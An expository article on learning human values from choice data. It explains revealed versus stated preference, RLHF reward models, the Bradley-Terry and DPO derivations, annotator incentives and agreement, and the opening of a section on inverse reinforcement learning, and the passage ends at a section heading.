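# Learning human preferences from choice data and the problem of cheap or costless feedback

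## What it means to learn values from choices, and what makes a choice cheap

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that uses people's choices to estimate what they value. A navigation system can learn from the routes people drive, a shop from what its customers buy, and a chatbot from which of two answers a reader picks. Developers then train a system to produce more of whatever scores highly on that estimate. Economists have drawn similar inferences for most of a century, usually from purchases, where the buyer gives something up to get the thing chosen. By contrast, the people who make most of the choices used to train language models spend no money and do not receive the answer they pick.

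### Why designers infer values instead of writing them down

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It needs a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the system does. This rule is easy to write for a board game but harder for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, the example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The designer would have to state the goal in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often reward behaviour that fits the rule but that nobody wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who try to recover people's objectives from data, with engineers, who typically take the objective as given and work on how to achieve it. When engineers can't write the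 objective down, they also have to recover it from data.

Instructions in ordinary language convey only part of what a person wants. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it. In their experiment, 267 subjects chose between two lotteries 13 times and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only a subject's choices, and another received only the instructions. On 13 new pairs, the copy with the choices correctly predicted 74% of the subjects' picks, compared with 71% for the copy with the instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of predictions from the written instructions.

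The gap is small, and the instructions worked better for about a quarter of the subjects. Instructions written by an AI in the subjects' place did about as well as the choice data, which suggests that the relevant information can be put into words but that people have trouble doing so.

### Behaviour, comparisons, ratings and user signals

Choice data comes in several forms. Behaviour is what people do for their own ends or to show a machine how to do something, such as choosing a route to work, filling a shopping basket, or guiding a robot arm by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the attempt to find a reward function that would explain such behaviour. Comparisons record which of two or more items someone says is better. Ratings score a single item, for instance from one to five. User signals are what people leave behind while using a product, such as a thumbs up or down, the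 time spent on a page, or the same question typed again. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses a finer division into six types, including corrections to what a system has done and descriptions of which features are good.

In all of these forms, a person selects one option from a set. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a general account on that observation. To interpret any piece of feedback, the designer specifies the options the person had and what each would mean for the machine's behaviour, then assumes that the person tends to pick options with higher reward. For example, someone who switches a robot off chose between pressing the switch, which stops the robot where it is, and doing nothing, which lets it carry on. The robot can therefore treat the press as a comparison in which the person preferred stopping to carrying on,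 and lower its estimate of the reward for whatever it was about to do.

The set of options determines how much a choice can reveal. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns about the rug but not the goal. If the person demonstrates a path instead, they choose it over every other path they could have shown, including those that never reach the goal, so the robot learns about both. However, while both options in a comparison are known, nobody observes the full set of options behind a demonstration, so the designer has to assume it, and a wrong assumption leads to a wrong reward.

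Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that did most to turn language models into usable assistants, usually learns from comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect preference data, typically by paying annotators to say which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and use the data to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer and gives each a score. The standard approach uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of picking A over B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. When several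 annotators judge the same answers, developers also have to combine their judgments, which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists as a separate step. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

### Utility, reward and preference

That procedure uses three terms from different fields. A preference is a comparative judgement, such as preferring A to B. Utility is a number that economists assign to options so that the preferred option gets the higher one. Reward is the number that a learning system is trained to maximise. RLHF converts preferences into rewards, and Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the book, objects that the two differ in kind. A reward is by construction a single quantity, whereas a person's preferences involve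 many considerations at once and can shift with the context and the wording of the question.

How much the numbers mean depends on whether the preferences they represent are ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal preferences give only an order. If a reader ranks three answers A, B, C, the scores 3, 2, 1 represent that ranking, and so do 300, 2, 1. Cardinal preferences also fix the relative size of the gaps, so we can compare the step from B to A with the step from C to B. Temperatures in degrees Celsius are cardinal in this sense, because the difference between 41 and 43 degrees equals the difference between 27 and 29. A developer who has to weigh a small improvement for many users against a large one for a few needs cardinal preferences. Annotators sometimes grade how much better one answer is, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these grades to "A beat B" before training the reward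 model.

Many nineteenth-century economists treated utility as a quantity of pleasure, measurable in principle. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto replaced this quantity with a scale of preferences, and Hicks and Allen, writing in 1934, ranked his demonstration that utility is immeasurable among his most important contributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes how Frank Ramsey, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, brought back cardinal numbers by inferring the size of the gaps between options from choices between gambles. The odds a person will accept to get A instead of B show how far apart the two are in utility.

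### Samuelson and the idea of revealed preference

If nobody can measure pleasure, economists need other evidence of what people prefer. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed using people's choices, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her purchase is evidence that she prefers the first. If she later buys the second basket when she can still afford the first, her choices conflict, and no stable preference of the assumed kind explains them. An observer needs to know only her income, her purchases and the prices she faced.

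Taken literally, this defines preference as choice, with no reference to the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists tend instead to regard preferences as mental rankings and choices as evidence of them. Samuelson himself may not have held the literal view. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews the early papers and finds that Samuelson advocated ordinal utility from about mid-1938. The weaker claim that choices are good evidence of preferences has survived, and it is all that AI researchers need.

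This argument relies heavily on the shopper's budget. Because her income is limited, buying one basket means going without the other. Economists therefore use the term revealed preference only for a preference inferred from a choice that has real consequences for the person making it. A stated preference is one that a person reports in answer to a question when nothing they value depends on the answer. Ofwat (2023), the water regulator for England and Wales, makes the same distinction in a review of ways to value things that have no market price. It notes that surveys can cover changes that have not happened yet, but that the choices in them are hypothetical. What people say they would pay can differ from what they do pay, which economists call hypothetical bias.

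Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, argue that a survey answer is ordinary economic behaviour as long as the respondent believes it may influence a decision they care about. For example, a resident who expects the council to read the results has a reason to choose one answer over another. If the answers cannot affect any decision, or if the respondent does not care about the outcome, every answer serves them equally well, and economic theory does not predict which one they will give. On this view, the format of the question matters less than whether the respondent believes the answer may affect a decision they care about.

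### Four things that "cheap" can mean

People who worry about cheap feedback may have any of four complaints in mind.

A choice is cheap in one sense if it is costless, meaning that nothing the chooser values depends on the answer. In a costly choice, the chooser gives up money, time or another good to get the option they pick.

A choice can also be cheap because it takes little effort. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds on average to answer. This speed was useful for those tasks, because about an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Such a quick answer is less reassuring when the annotator has to find an error in a long legal argument.

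Another complaint is that raters do not bear the consequences of the answers they rate. Someone who approves a plausible but wrong answer about a tax form will never file the form. This is different from having nothing at stake in the rating. An annotator who earns a bonus for agreeing with colleagues has a stake in the rating but does not suffer from bad advice, while a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down bears the consequences of the answer whichever rating they give.

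Lastly, the label may cost the collector little, though many labels are expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor as one of the smaller ones, and reports that buyers must book annotators for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Judgements from an AI model are far cheaper. Lambert calls the label free when a program can check the answer, for instance whether a reply uses only lower-case letters as the prompt required.

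A company might pay a cardiologist by the hour to compare two answers about drug doses. She reads both closely, looks up an interaction and writes a note explaining her verdict. Her labels are expensive and careful. But she will take neither dose, has no patient waiting for the answer, and earns the same fee whichever answer she picks. Two of the four complaints apply to her in full, and the other two do not apply. Different combinations of the four apply to other sources of data.

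| Who chooses | At stake in the pick | Effort | Lives with the result | Cost to the collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist comparing two answers | Nothing | High | No | High |
| Contractor comparing two short clips | Nothing | Seconds | No | Low |
| User pressing a thumb | Little or nothing | One press | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Shopper buying shoes | The price, and the other pair | Varies | Yes | Low, since the shop keeps records anyway |

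A shop can record purchases for almost nothing, even though each one costs the shopper money. Data that is cheap to collect can therefore come from choices with something at stake, and paying annotators more does not by itself give them a stake in what they pick. Below, "cheap feedback" means feedback that takes little effort to give or little money to collect, and "costless feedback" means feedback from choices with nothing at stake for the person choosing.

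### When picking A over B has an opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative forgone. A forced choice between two answers has this cost only if the chooser receives what they pick. For example, a diner who orders soup instead of salad gives up the salad, but a passer-by who tells a pollster that the soup looks nicer gives up nothing, because they won't be served either dish.

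A little notation makes the condition exact. Let *v*(A) and *v*(B) be what the two options are worth to the chooser, let A be the better one, and let *p* be the probability that the chooser actually gets the option picked. Picking B by mistake, or out of indifference to the task, then costs the chooser

*p* × (*v*(A) − *v*(B)).

The value of *p* is one for the diner but zero for an annotator, so the whole expression is zero for the annotator, however much the two answers differ. She loses no more by choosing carelessly between a brilliant answer and a dangerous one than between two near-copies.

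The formula also shows how an experimenter can create a cost without honouring every choice. Ellis and Huang paid out one decision per subject, drawn at random from four sets of 13, only one of which held the subject's second-round choices. If the four sets were equally likely, each of those choices had a one in 52 chance of being paid out. That gave subjects only a weak incentive to think for long, but it still favoured the lottery they found more attractive, since picking the other could only hurt them. (The "stated preferences" in the experiment were written instructions with the same money at stake, so it compares choices with instructions, not real stakes with none.) Work on AI feedback has seldom provided even this much incentive. The labellers in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) entered the most they would pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse, which economists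 call willingness to pay. They paid nothing, although the paper describes the ideal procedure as one that sometimes takes the money and hands over the good.

Annotators do have other stakes. A company may compare their labels with answers its own staff wrote, and drop annotators who differ too often. That gives an annotator a reason to work out what the checker wants, which may not be the answer she thinks better. She may also hope that her labels will improve a model she uses, and Carson and Groves would count even a small perceived chance of influence as a stake. But her label is one among many thousands, so her *p* is tiny. An annotator with no view loses nothing by choosing an answer anyway, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotations record no real preference.

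The harm done by a missing opportunity cost depends on what the developer takes the label to be. Coyne points out that annotators may be doing any of three jobs. They may be extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, such as judging which answer best fits company policy. They may be giving evidence about a fact or about what their community finds offensive. Or they may be exercising authority, as a representative sample of the public that has a right to decide how the system behaves. An annotator who applies a company's policy needs to understand it and take care, and a personal stake in the outcome would interfere. Similarly, when a cardiologist compares doses, the developer wants her knowledge, not her personal preferences. Developers rely on Samuelson's inference only when they read a pick as a sign of what the annotator, or people like her, would want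 for themselves, but the annotator has no budget like the one that made the shopper's purchase informative.

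## Turning comparisons into a reward model

A shopper who pays £20 extra for one pair of shoes shows that she values it at least £20 more than the other. An annotator pays nothing to pick one response over another, so the pick alone shows which response they prefer but not by how much. RLHF requires numerical rewards, so it estimates them using a statistical model of how people choose.

### From prompts to picks

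The procedure starts with prompts that resemble what users will ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that later developers adapted, which OpenAI used to build the InstructGPT family of models from GPT-3. Most of the prompts were requests that customers had sent to an OpenAI model, and the team used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. OpenAI's language models generated four to nine answers to each prompt, and one of about 40 contractors ranked them from best to worst.

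A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. These pairs share a prompt and a reader, so they are not independent. According to Lambert, a reward model overfits if developers scatter them through the training data. To avoid this, Ouyang and colleagues processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses, which also stopped prompts with nine answers from outweighing prompts with four.

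Annotators' choices depend on the instructions developers give them. In the experiments for OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), annotators favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the source text, because OpenAI had asked them only to make sure the summaries were accurate, and the models learned to copy. In a 2020 follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave annotators detailed instructions and regular comments on their work. OpenAI's own account, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, adds that the company paid about 80 contractors by the hour rather than by the number of summaries they judged, which removed a reason to rush.

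The reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. Training fits these numbers to the annotators' choices, which requires an assumption about how the values of the answers affect which one an annotator picks.

### Random utility and the Bradley–Terry probability

Economists describe noisy choice with random utility models. Each time a person considers an option, they form an impression of it that equals its value to them plus a random error:

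*u*(A) = *v*(A) + *e*(A).

A person comparing two options forms an impression of each, equal to its value to them plus a random error, and picks the option that makes the better impression. The error covers everything the observer does not record, such as a lapse of attention or a passing mood. To calculate the probability of a choice, the observer has to assume a distribution for the error. A convenient one is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to describe the largest of many random draws. The chance that a standard Gumbel error falls below *x* is exp(−exp(−*x*)).

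Write Δ for the difference in value, *v*(A) − *v*(B). If the error on A happens to be *x*, then A wins whenever the error on B is below *x* + Δ. Averaging over all values of *x* gives

*P*(A over B) = ∫ exp(−*x*) exp(−exp(−*x*)) × exp(−exp(−(*x* + Δ))) d*x*.

Everything before the multiplication sign is the Gumbel density for A's error, and what follows it is the chance that B's error is small enough. Substituting *t* = exp(−*x*) turns this into the integral of exp(−*t*(1 + exp(−Δ))) from zero to infinity, so

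*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = σ(Δ),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model. A difference of zero gives A a 50% chance, a difference of one gives 73%, two gives 88% and three gives 95%. Bradley and Terry reached the same formula in 1952 by assuming that each item has a positive strength and wins in proportion to it. Economists know it as the binary logit, and Rawat traces its use in economics to Daniel McFadden's work on choice in 1974.

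The formula assumes that all annotators and all pairs are equally noisy. It applies the same error distribution to a specialist who checks each claim and a tired contractor who skims, and to a pair of short jokes and a pair of legal memos.

### Fitting the scores

Developers look for the scores that make the observed picks most probable. In practice they minimise the average of

−log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)),

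where *r* is the reward model's score. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls towards zero as the chosen answer pulls ahead and grows without limit as it drops behind. The pull on the scores from each label is equal to the probability that the model gave to the opposite pick. A label that the model already expected with 95% confidence therefore has little effect, while one that contradicts the model's confident prediction has a large effect.

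Suppose ten annotators compare each pair among three answers to one prompt. Eight prefer A to B, which on its own implies a score gap of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Six prefer B to C, which implies a gap of 0.41. If each answer has a single score, A must then lead C by 1.80, and 86% of annotators should prefer A to C, but only seven of the ten do. No three scores can reproduce all three results, so the fit is a compromise, with scores of 0 for C, 0.15 for B and 1.17 for A.

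| Pair | Observed share for the first answer | Fitted gap | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 1.03 | 74% |
| B against C | 60% | 0.15 | 54% |
| A against C | 70% | 1.17 | 76% |

The misfit might be due to chance, since ten picks per pair is a small sample, or annotators may be judging different pairs by different standards, for instance comparing A with B on accuracy and A with C on tone. The fitted scores are the same in either case.

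### Training the language model, with and without a reward model

The language model in training, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, now writes answers to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the policy gives answer *y* to a certain prompt, and π₀(*y*) the probability that it would have done so before this stage. Developers maximise

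average reward − λ × (average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))).

The average logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. If the policy moves further away, it can find answers that the reward model scores too highly, a problem called overoptimisation.

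This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(*r*(*y*)/λ) and divides by a constant *Z* so that the probabilities add up to one. A small difference in reward can therefore produce a large difference in probability. If two answers start out equally likely and 80% of annotators prefer the first, the reward gap is 1.39. With λ at 1, the optimal policy gives the first answer four times as often as the second. With λ at 0.1, it gives the first about a million times as often, so users would almost never see an answer that a fifth of the annotators preferred.

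Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. It starts by turning the solution round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

*r*(*y*) = λ log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + λ log *Z*.

Nobody can compute *Z* for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry probability uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. Putting the expression into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves

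−log σ(λ log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − λ log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))).

Developers can minimise this loss on the comparisons with ordinary supervised training. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. Developers no longer have to run a reward model or a reinforcement learning algorithm, but the policy learns from a fixed set of pairs instead of having its own new answers scored as it changes. Lambert recounts that the method produced no influential models for several months, then became a standard choice for openly released models once developers found that it needed a lower learning rate.

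DPO simplifies the computation but does not change how the labels are interpreted. It still assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and Rawat notes that it also still merges different annotators' judgements into one score without a rule for how much each person should count.

### What the comparisons identify

Comparisons determine the differences between a reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt, but not the level of those scores, because the loss stays the same if every answer to a prompt gains 100 points. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that this shift can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 2 for a poem and 1 for a tax answer is therefore no evidence that the poem is better of its kind. Stiennon and colleagues had to set a zero point, which they did by adjusting the scores so that human-written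 summaries averaged zero.

Rawat gives an example in which the missing levels reverse the order of two rewards. The owner of an engine can keep it or replace it. Keeping it has a true reward of 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, while replacing it has a true reward of −0.5 at both. Rawat derives the optimal policy from these rewards, then applies the DPO formula to recover the rewards from the policy. The recovered rewards for keeping and replacing are 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. The gaps between them, 1.5 and 0.7, match the true gaps, so the policy makes the right choice in each state. But keeping the engine now appears slightly better at high mileage than at low mileage, although its true reward there is a fifth as large.

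Rewards are measured in units of the assumed noise. If the errors have size *s*, the probability of picking A is σ(Δ/*s*), so the data determine only the ratio Δ/*s*, and developers set *s* to one. Suppose 80% of annotators pick the better of two answers. If they became careful enough to halve their errors but valued the answers the same, that share would rise to 94% and the fitted gap would double. A developer can offset a uniform change like this by adjusting λ.

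No single adjustment can correct for noise that varies across kinds of pairs. Suppose annotators care twice as much about legal accuracy as about tone, so that the true gap is 2 for accuracy and 1 for tone. Tone is easy to judge, with errors of size 1, but judging accuracy takes research that few annotators do, so those errors are of size 4. The fitted gap will be 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for tone, and the policy will improve tone even where that reduces accuracy. Low-effort feedback can distort a reward model in this way even when every annotator is honest and has the right priorities.

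### One label per pair

Real datasets seldom have ten picks for each pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that often at most one person labels a pair. If one annotator picks A over B and nobody else compares them, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and practically zero at 10.

The reward model's gap stays finite for other reasons. Developers typically train on the data only once, which Lambert describes as the usual precaution against overfitting. More importantly, the model has to fit thousands of other pairs using the same internal features. If answers with a working code example win 90% of the time against answers without one, the model will learn a gap of about 2.2 for that feature and apply it to pairs that nobody has compared.

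The reward model therefore estimates strength of preference from how consistently a feature wins. It will learn a large gap when people agree unanimously, even about something they hardly care about, such as a misplaced comma. People can also split evenly over something that matters a great deal to each of them, such as whether a medical answer should state the odds of survival, and the model will then learn a gap near zero. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* formalizes this lack of information as an impossibility result about ordinal data.

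Some developers have also asked annotators how much better the preferred answer is. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap inside the loss, so that an answer marked as much better had to outscore the other by more. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as training scaled up.

Generalising across pairs also requires assumptions about who labels what. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat each prompt and its two answers as a treatment given to a person, as in a medical trial, and list the conditions under which observed choices would predict choices on new text. One is that no hidden factor affects both which texts a person sees and how they judge them. This condition fails easily when people rate answers to their own questions. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and like them. A reward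 model without information about who asked may learn to reward jargon for everyone who raises such a topic.

Every combination of relevant features must also have some chance of appearing in the data. Complete answers are rarely short, so it is hard to tell from the comparisons whether annotators reward completeness or length. Collecting more labels from the same source makes the estimate more precise but does not separate the two. Developers would have to generate the missing combinations, for instance by asking a model to shorten complete answers.

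### Judging the outcome or the decision

The labels discussed so far compare two finished answers. When a system acts over many steps, annotators compare stretches of behaviour, and it is less obvious what they are judging. The usual assumption is that they tend to prefer the stretch with the larger partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. Alternatively, they may judge the quality of the decisions and tend to prefer the stretch with less regret. Regret is the amount by which the decisions in a stretch fall short of the best ones available, including their effect on future rewards.

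*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery game to study the difference between partial return and regret. A vehicle loses one point per move, gains one point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal, which ends the game. Suppose the goal is ten moves away, so the best possible total is 40. One path goes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin, for a partial return of −2. Another goes three moves towards the goal, for a partial return of −3. Someone who judges by partial return prefers the detour. But after the detour the goal is 13 moves away and the best achievable total has dropped to 35, a regret of 5, while the direct path has a regret of zero.

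Partial return and regret also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, even though it may have been a bad decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore consider a third statistic, the change in expected return, which counts both the rewards collected during a stretch of behavior and the return expected from the state where it ends. This statistic equals negative regret when the results of actions are certain, but otherwise it also includes the effects of luck.

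Knox and colleagues had found that regret described people's choices better than partial return did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then asked whether people could learn to choose the way an algorithm assumes they do. They first taught subjects the point values, so that they could check the subjects' choices against a known reward function, and then tried three kinds of intervention.

The strongest intervention was to display each path's partial return or regret beside it. Around 40 people in each group labelled between 35 and 50 pairs, and their picks moved clearly towards whichever statistic they saw. But this works only when the designer already knows the reward function and so has no need to learn it. Training people to calculate one of the statistics is more practical. After this training, the picks of ten people per group on 50 pairs again moved clearly towards the statistic they had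 learned. When subjects trained on the delivery game and then labelled a different game, however, only the partial-return training still influenced their picks. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and they note that untrained subjects' picks were already close to the regret model.

The easiest intervention was to change the question. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices towards the partial return model. The effect was small but statistically significant. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage choices that fit the change-in-expected-return model instead shifted them significantly towards the regret model.

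Conforming to a model also did not guarantee a better reward function. People trained on partial return followed it closely, but the reward functions fitted to their choices performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to an identifiability problem with partial return. One such problem is that adding a fixed bonus to every step does not change which path in a pair has the larger sum, because both paths have the same number of steps. But a large enough bonus would make it best for the vehicle to drive around forever.

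These studies used small groups and simple games, and the experimenters gave the subjects the values to apply. The results still show that the same person, with the same values, can give different labels when the wording changes. The choice of statistic matters little for ordinary chatbot training, because developers usually treat a whole answer as one step. It matters more for agents that carry out long tasks, where an annotator may have to decide whether a reckless shortcut that happened to work deserves a good label.

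### What raters believe about the agent

To judge a decision, an annotator must predict what will happen next, which depends on how capable the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If an annotator assumes perfect driving and prefers the cliff road, a car that steers imperfectly may learn to take it and then go over the edge.

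In the modified regret model, annotators compare each action with what they believe this agent would achieve, rather than with what a perfect agent could achieve. If an annotator misjudges the value of an action by at most δ, the trained policy provably loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return, where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, an error of one point can reduce expected return by up to 100 points. The proof covers a simple case, with noise-free labels and a policy that can follow all of them.

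Another simulation used artificial annotators on a grid with cliffs. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, and the annotators labelled its paths based on different assumptions about that rate.

| Agent's rate of random moves | Return if annotators assume no random moves | Return if annotators know the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

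Accurate beliefs helped a little with clumsier agents, but annotators did better to assume that an only slightly clumsy agent was perfect. The simulation therefore supports telling annotators about an agent's serious limitations more than it supports always giving them accurate beliefs.

The researchers tested whether real people's labels depend on such beliefs by showing some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. People who had seen the crashes preferred caution more often than people who had seen good driving (*p* = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The size of the effect among ordinary annotators is uncertain because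 the analysis included only the 146 of 259 participants who passed attention checks, and only the answers in which they were extremely confident.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators how the current system behaves before they label, and updating the examples as training proceeds. They add that the examples must be representative. A company that showed only its agent's successes could push annotators towards riskier labels without changing the instructions.

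### How often raters agree

Annotators in the early OpenAI studies agreed about three quarters of the time, where coin flips would give 50%. If they had been applying a common standard with little error, they would nearly always have agreed. Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced their training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and that a separate group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. In the summarisation project, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

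These rates limit how well any reward model can predict individual labels. Suppose all pairs are equally hard and two annotators agree 73% of the time. Each must then pick the more popular answer about 84% of the time, so a reward model that always chose the popular answer would match about 84% of labels. If instead some pairs are obvious and the rest are coin flips, the same agreement rate implies a limit of 73%. A developer whose reward model matches 75% of held-out labels may therefore have a mediocre model or one that has learned nearly everything it could. Collecting several labels for each pair in a sample would help the developer tell which.

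Agreement is also weak evidence of quality, since annotators who all prefer copied sentences will agree with each other. For that reason, the 2020 team measured annotators' agreement with researchers, but this makes the researchers' taste the standard. OpenAI acknowledged this and wrote that for tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour, members of the affected groups should help define it. Low agreement is equally hard to interpret, because it can come from carelessness, real differences in taste, or annotators who have no preference and pick anyway.

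### Human comparisons in current training

In 2022, InstructGPT's reward signal came entirely from comparisons by paid annotators. Developers now combine such comparisons with judgements by AI models and with verifiable rewards, which a program gives when an answer passes a check, such as matching the known solution to a maths problem. Leading companies do not publish their full methods, so the best evidence of current practice comes from developers who release their models openly.

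Lambert's account of successive training recipes shows verifiable rewards taking a larger role. Tülu 3, a 2024 open project that Lambert worked on, used about a million examples of good answers, then about a million preference pairs, and finally a short stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, made verifiable rewards the main stage. Its developers trained it on problems with checkable answers until progress levelled off, and used reward models based on general preferences only in a last round, alongside more checkable problems.

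In several recipes from 2026, developers train separate copies of a model for different skills, each with its own examples and extensive reinforcement learning. They then train a single model to imitate all of these specialists on text that the single model generates. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was the first model with a technical report on this method, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Kimi K3 has nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each have more than ten. Lambert stresses that companies are far from unanimous about the method.

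AI judges now make some of the comparisons. In the simplest form, a developer gives a language model the prompt, both answers and written instructions, and asks which answer is better. In one widely copied set of instructions, the judge is told to ignore the order and length of the answers, because such models tend to be biased by both. Rawat cites a 2023 study in which labels from an off-the-shelf model produced results on a par with human labels for summarisation and dialogue. But Lambert finds that language models acting as judges still tend to trail purpose-built reward models on benchmarks that test how well a system ranks answers.

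Verifiable rewards, such as whether code passes a test, avoid most of the problems in this section because they involve no annotator whose noise or beliefs need modelling. Human comparisons are still needed for qualities that programs cannot check. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Reasonable people also differ on these.

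Replacing annotators with an AI judge doesn't change the mathematics, but it does change what the scores describe. Rawat points out that the preferences now come from the judge's training and the principles its developer wrote down, rather than from a sample of people. A developer with a million labels from such a judge can estimate its picks very precisely and still not know how often users would agree with them.

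## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Developers can also learn from the choices people make in their own lives, without asking them anything. Suppose a woman on foot comes to a bridge with a 2-dollar toll and walks ten extra minutes to a free one. If developers assume that she knew the toll and cared only about time and money, they can infer that ten minutes were worth less to her than 2 dollars, so she values her time at less than 12 dollars an hour. Unlike an annotator's pick, her choice lets them express her preference in dollars.

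Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies this reasoning to long series of choices, in which each choice affects what the person can do next.

### Choices with later consequences

The usual model of such a series is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states *s*, such as the places where a driver can be
- a set of actions *a*, such as the turns available there
- transition probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′
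- a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*)
- a discount factor γ between zero and one, the weight on each later step relative to the one before.

A policy π specifies what the person does in each state. The value *V*(*s*) of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the person can expect from there on, and the value of taking a particular action is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × (average of *V*(*s*′)).

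Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a policy, or a record of what someone did, and tries to find a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which takes the reward function as given and searches for the best policy.

An engineer who only wants a machine to repeat recorded behaviour can train it to imitate the record. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, preferred to estimate the reward because it is often a much shorter description of the task. An estimated reward can also be used to predict what people would do in conditions absent from the record. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax has been so high for so long, with so little change in the rate, that past data cannot show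 what a cut would do. Economists estimated drivers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars, then simulated other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol made most citizens better off, raised revenue and reduced emissions.

### Ng and Russell's inequalities

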